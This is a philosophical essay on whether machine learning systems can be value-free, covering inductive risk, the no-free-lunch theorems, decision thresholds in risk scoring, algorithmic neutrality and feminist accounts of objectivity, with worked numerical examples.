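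Arguments about bias in AI often blame only the data. In 2020 a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems "are biased when data is biased". Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives an example in which the data were accurate. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start. So a rule can disadvantage a group even when the data contain no mistakes to correct. But the example doesn't show that every rule must disadvantage a group, since the boards could have assigned pupils in random order.

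### The value-free ideal

Philosophers have debated a similar question about science for decades. The value-free ideal holds that moral and political values should play no part in drawing conclusions from evidence, though they may influence which questions scientists study. The ideal also allows epistemic values, the qualities that people take as signs of a true theory. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, listed accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

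*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on explaining how neural networks work, distinguishes the ideal that scientists should keep values out of their work from the claim that they can. The usual argument against the ideal is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if scientists can't keep values out, they have no duty to. This argument works against an absolute ban, but less well against the version the paper quotes, which asks scientists only to minimize the influence of values, because people can reduce something they can't eliminate.

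*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that support for the ideal of value-free science seems to have declined among philosophers since 2000. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes the ideal as "dead and buried" in machine learning, though philosophers of science still argue about it. The arguments that persuaded people to reject the ideal differ a good deal in strength.

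### What the data leave open

One argument starts from the fact that many rules fit any finite set of data. Suppose the bank groups its past borrowers by how much they already owed. Those who owed one month's pay defaulted 2% of the time, those who owed two months' pay 4%, and those who owed three months' pay 6%. For an applicant who owes four months' pay, the straight line through these points, y = 2x, predicts a default rate of 8%, where x is the number of months' pay owed and y is the default rate in percent. The curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through the same three points, because the added product is zero at 1, 2 and 3. It predicts 14% for the applicant, and subtracting the product instead of adding it gives 2%.

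Records of borrowers who owed four months' pay would rule out at least two of these predictions. But multiplying the product by (x − 4) produces new curves that pass through all four points and give different predictions for a fifth. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Most people would choose the straight line because they expect risk to rise steadily with debt. They may well be right, but that expectation doesn't come from the three points.

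The no-free-lunch theorems state the problem precisely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier bowls, whether the next will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule is right on all three mornings in one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three histories, and on no mornings in the remaining history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average, so expecting tomorrow's bowl to be like today's works no better than expecting the opposite.

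The result depends heavily on treating the histories as equally likely. If they are, then after two tasty bowls a third is as likely to be bad as tasty, so the past contains no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, doesn't believe the world is like this either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he describes the equal probabilities as a mathematical tool. He also warns that rejecting them isn't enough to justify a particular algorithm, because someone still has to say which problems are more likely than others.

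Wolpert describes two scientists who have the same set of algorithms. One chooses the algorithm that does best on held-out data, and the other chooses the one that does worst. Without some assumption about the world, there is no reason to expect the first scientist to predict new cases better, although Wolpert finds it hard to imagine anyone preferring the second scientist's method.

The theorems therefore prove that no method of learning is best for every possible world, and that every learner needs assumptions that its data don't supply. They don't prove that all methods work equally well in the actual world. One standard method picks, from a fixed set of candidate models, the one with the fewest errors in training. Learning theorists can prove that if the set isn't too rich and there are enough examples from the same source as the new cases, this method will very probably pick a model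 nearly as good as the best in the set. But every model in the set may be bad, and choosing the set requires assumptions.

### Whether the assumptions have to be moral ones

In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that choosing a theory always requires non-epistemic values. Without assumptions, accuracy gives no basis for choosing between hypotheses, and neither does simplicity unless simple hypotheses are shown to be more accurate. Moral and political values are then natural candidates for guiding the choice.

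Sterkenburg argues in *Values in Machine Learning* that this conclusion is hasty, because beliefs about the subject, rather than values, can supply what the data don't. His example is a network that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it on the assumptions that a detector for a feature such as a curved stroke will be useful all over the image if it is useful in one place, and that shifting a digit slightly doesn't turn it into another digit. These assumptions didn't come from the training data, but they are beliefs about images, and whether they are true doesn't depend on morality.

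Other choices had no such basis. The network learned by small adjustments, which require a loss that changes smoothly, so the engineers used squared error even though a count of misread digits would have been closer to what they cared about. Sterkenburg accepts that practical choices like this are inevitable, but leaves open whether to class them with moral and social values. If convenience counts as a value, every learning system contains values, including the one that reads postcodes. Few people object to a smooth loss function on moral grounds, so this conclusion is much weaker than the one critics of risk scores usually have in mind.

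Even the program for reading handwritten digits required value judgments, not just choices of convenience, once it had a practical use. Its training images came from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, and somebody had to judge whether this handwriting was representative enough. Many Europeans, for instance, put a bar through their sevens. A post office that installed the program would also have to decide how many misdirected letters to accept.

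### The cost of a mistake

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, based the best-known argument against the value-free ideal on decisions of this kind. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was enough.

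Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk. Johnson applies the argument to a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable if the program switched on the lights in an office, but not if it controlled a self-driving car's brakes.

For a yes-or-no verdict, we can calculate how the costs matter. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released. Flagging him costs, on average, 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Not flagging him costs p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p is above a threshold t:

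t = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold t is 0.5, and the system flags a defendant with a score of 0.6. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, t is 0.8, and the system doesn't flag the same defendant. The bank's 10% threshold for loans came from the same formula. More records might change the defendant's score, but they can't establish how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one.

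### Reporting only the probability

A natural reply is that the scientist, or the model, should report the 0.6 and leave the decision to someone else. Philosophers usually credit this reply to Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1956. The reply suits machine learning because one score can serve several decisions. As Johnson notes, a judge could use a COMPAS score to refuse bail or to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, and a mistake would have different consequences in each case. Sterkenburg adds that Jeffrey was less committed to the reply than people think. Jeffrey mainly argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, and he saw great difficulties in the view that scientists only report probabilities.

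Rudner anticipated the reply in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 0.6, which could also be wrong. Suppose the figure comes from 50 people similar to the defendant, of whom 30 committed a crime. In a group that small, chance could easily have moved the figure by seven percentage points. The analyst could add 200 less similar people, of whom 90 committed a crime. The estimate would then be 120 out of 250, or 0.48, which is less affected by chance but perhaps less relevant to this defendant. With a threshold of 0.5, the choice between the two estimates determines whether he is flagged.

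A defender of the value-free ideal can answer that the analyst needn't consider jail, because she could test both methods on other defendants and use whichever predicts better. Jeffrey's supporters also deny that having a degree of confidence means accepting anything, because having confidence isn't an act. Their opponents reply that real scientists don't have exact probabilities in mind and must decide what to report. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

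Johnson grants, for the sake of argument, that a program which only updated probabilities might escape the problem of inductive risk, since a computer comes closer than a person to the ideal reasoner who does just this. But most programs in use also sort people into classes or trigger a decision, and those that only give scores still influence the officials who read them. Her other argument, that values enter into the choice of how to calculate the probabilities, applies even to a program that only updates them.

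The concession matters more than Johnson suggests, because a court or a bank can buy a program that only estimates probabilities and publicly set the threshold itself. The threshold would still contain a value judgment, but one made by the people responsible for it.

### Whether epistemic and social values can be separated

The value-free ideal also depends on a clear line between epistemic values and all others, which the philosopher Helen Longino disputes. She compares Kuhn's list with one drawn from feminist work on science, which includes novelty, attention to differences between things, and usefulness for human needs. Novelty conflicts with consistency, a value on Kuhn's list that favours theories that agree with accepted ones. If the accepted theories overlook women, a scientist who insists on consistency will help preserve that omission, and one who prefers novelty may do so in order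 to change it. Longino concludes that the choice depends on social values whichever virtue the scientist prefers.

Johnson also reads Longino as making the deeper claim that what counts as simple or consistent already depends on the scientist's society. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, research showed that many women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and some still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. The original researchers had simplified their work by treating the male body as standard.

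This example supports Longino less clearly than Johnson thinks. The assumption that one dose suited everyone was false, and measuring how quickly women cleared the drug would have shown this. A defender of the line can therefore explain the mistake entirely in terms of accuracy. Social values better explain why researchers chose that simplification and why nobody corrected it for two decades.

Accuracy itself is a harder case for the defender, because there is more than one way to measure it. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers and must choose between two models.

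| | Actual default rate | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Second group | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Model A does better on squared error, with an average loss 0.004 above that of a perfect model, compared with 0.020 for model B. Model B does better on the logarithmic loss used to train language models, at 0.044 above a perfect model compared with 0.072 for model A, because this loss heavily penalizes a model for nearly ruling out something that happens one time in ten. Both measures are standard, and a model that gave the true rates would score best on both. Neither model does, and the two measures rank them differently, so the choice of measure decides which group's risk the bank will underestimate.

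The conditions of a test also matter. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) examines how deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, came to dominate the field after winning an image recognition contest in 2012. Some models may do better with little data and others with a lot, so researchers who test on huge datasets with powerful computers will tend to prefer deep learning. Dotan and Milli argue that such tests favour organizations with money and data, and do some harm to privacy and the environment. Researchers can choose these tests while thinking only about accuracy.

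Sterkenburg offers the best defence of the line between epistemic and other considerations. He accepts that real design choices mix the two, but thinks people can still tell them apart. He borrows a distinction between the reason that motivates someone and the reason that justifies what they do. A politician who owns nursing homes may vote for better care for the elderly to make money, but the needs of the elderly can still justify the vote. Similarly, an engineer might choose a type of network because it is fashionable, but the justification for using it on images is that useful features recur across them. The proofs in learning theory also don't depend on anyone's politics.

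The distinction seems worth keeping. Without it, nobody could explain what is wrong with a scientist who ignores signs that smoking causes cancer because a tobacco company pays her. But it isn't enough to defend the value-free ideal. Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that engineers can't design a working system on epistemic grounds alone.

### Neutrality relative to an aim

*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) holds that an algorithm is neutral only if no value other than its aim plays a role in how it produces its results. The aim of a search engine is to rank pages by relevance. In June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and the British price-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to the 70s, while staying near the top on Yahoo. The European Union later fined Google €2.42 billion for unfairly favouring its own shopping service. If Google ranked its own pages above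 more relevant ones to make money, its algorithm was not neutral, because profit took priority over relevance.

Values can also settle choices that a system's aim leaves open. Suppose a child searches for "hurricane" out of curiosity, and the search engine scores pages on detail and on coverage of famous storms. One page scores 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights, both average 0.6, so whichever criterion gets slightly more weight decides which page ranks first. Phillips-Brown argues that the idea of relevance doesn't determine the weights, so something else has to. He grants that a searcher's purpose sometimes does, but a child who just wants to explore has no such purpose.

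Choosing at random doesn't restore neutrality. For example, a newspaper might be able to interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If each candidate has an equal chance, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If each party has an equal chance, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight. The newspaper has to decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties.

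Many systems that judge people have aims with similar gaps. Phillips-Brown describes an algorithm that sorts foster children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return to their families. The idea of high risk doesn't determine whether it begins at 10%, 20% or 50%. Giving defendants a single score for both flight and re-arrest requires weighing one against the other. In all these cases complete neutrality is impossible, but designers don't have to let other values override the aim.

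Some complaints about bias are stronger than others. It is pointless to complain that a search engine's ranking reflects some value beyond relevance, because every ranking does. But a company can fairly complain that a less relevant page outranks its own, or that the search engine should have used different values where relevance didn't settle the order. Overriding a system's aim can also be right. For example, a search engine should refuse to show child sexual abuse images even when they are relevant to a search.

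Global neutrality, which excludes every outside value, is usually impossible, so Google might promise only local neutrality, which excludes values of one kind, such as political values, from its rankings. But if its engineers give a lot of weight to how well known things are, a small political party will rank lower, even if nobody at Google thought about politics. The party could reasonably object that another weighting would have been just as faithful to relevance, unless its pages were less relevant under every weighting. Developers who choose among definitions of political neutrality for a chatbot face the same kind of complaint.

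The account depends on identifying the aim correctly. The health-care score was close to neutral as a prediction of cost, but as a way of finding patients who needed a nurse, it put cost ahead of need. Phillips-Brown takes the aim as given and acknowledges that an aim can itself favour some groups over others. A designer can also make neutrality easier to achieve by narrowing the aim. "Find the dangerous defendants" leaves almost everything open, while "Estimate the chance of re-arrest within two years, with the smallest squared error, for people like those released in Broward County" leaves much less open, but only because somebody has already chosen the label, the period, the measure of error and the population.

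### Objectivity that allows for values

Even if every useful system contains values, some could still be objective, unless objectivity means freedom from values. Rudner wanted to rework the idea of objectivity, and thought scientists would come closer to it by stating exactly which value judgments they were making. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, also gives up the ideal, but she still limits how values may enter a scientist's reasoning.

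Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason to accept or reject a claim, as when a scientist discards evidence that a virus escaped from a laboratory because she fears a war. In an indirect role, a value helps determine how much evidence is enough. Douglas allows only the indirect role when scientists judge what the evidence supports. A court that raises its threshold for detention from 0.5 to 0.8 to avoid jailing harmless people uses its values indirectly. An official who lowered a defendant's score from 0.6 to 0.4 because the defendant was a friend would be using values directly.

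Values in an indirect role have limited influence, whereas a value in a direct role could change any score. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes nothing for a defendant with a score of 0.3 or 0.95, so the better a model separates people, the fewer verdicts depend on the court's values.

Designers can also hide the indirect role of values inside a number. When the bank counted defaults five times as heavily in training, borrowers with a 10% default rate got a score of 36%. If it then refused everyone who scored above 50%, it would refuse the same people as a bank with an unweighted model and a threshold of one in six, provided both models fitted the data perfectly. Anyone can see the second bank's caution in its threshold, but a customer of the first bank, which is just as cautious, could easily mistake the 36% for her real chance of default.

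Johnson discusses a method by Johndrow and Lum that keeps the value judgment visible. It is designed to make predictions of re-arrest independent of race, and it has a setting for how far the distribution of scores may differ between groups. Johndrow and Lum set it to zero because they distrusted arrest records as a measure of crime, and they left it to policymakers and ethicists to judge whether equal distributions were the right goal. Johnson doubts that the same setting would suit every group. Women commit fewer crimes than men, for example, so forcing their scores to match men's would make little sense.

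Douglas's distinction doesn't determine how much weight to give each kind of error. A police chief who gave false alarms no weight would get a threshold of zero from Rudner's formula and flag everybody, even though he used his values only indirectly. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* summarizes a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, under which values may influence an inquiry as long as they don't drive it to a predetermined conclusion. The chief would fail this test, because with a threshold of zero no evidence short of certainty could clear anyone. But a chief who considered a false alarm a tenth as bad as a miss would pass, and people could still disagree with him.

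Longino argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals. A community is objective to the extent that it has public places for criticism, changes its views in response, shares standards that critics can appeal to, and gives people a hearing regardless of their wealth or power. The dispute over COMPAS met some of these conditions, since both sides published their analyses and an outsider found a mistake in ProPublica's data. It fell short on others, because the formula stayed secret and defendants had little say. Johnson proposes review boards for machine learning, like those for medical experiments. These would give critics a regular place to be heard. Longino's conditions concern how a community argues, so a community that meets them can still reach a false conclusion, especially if all its members share an assumption.

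Sandra Harding, another feminist philosopher, addresses this weakness with "strong objectivity." It requires researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence, and to start from the lives of people research usually overlooks when choosing their questions. A team that started with patients who live far from a clinic might have asked early on whether low medical bills meant good health. Overlooked people can be wrong and don't all agree, so their experience is a better source of questions than of answers.
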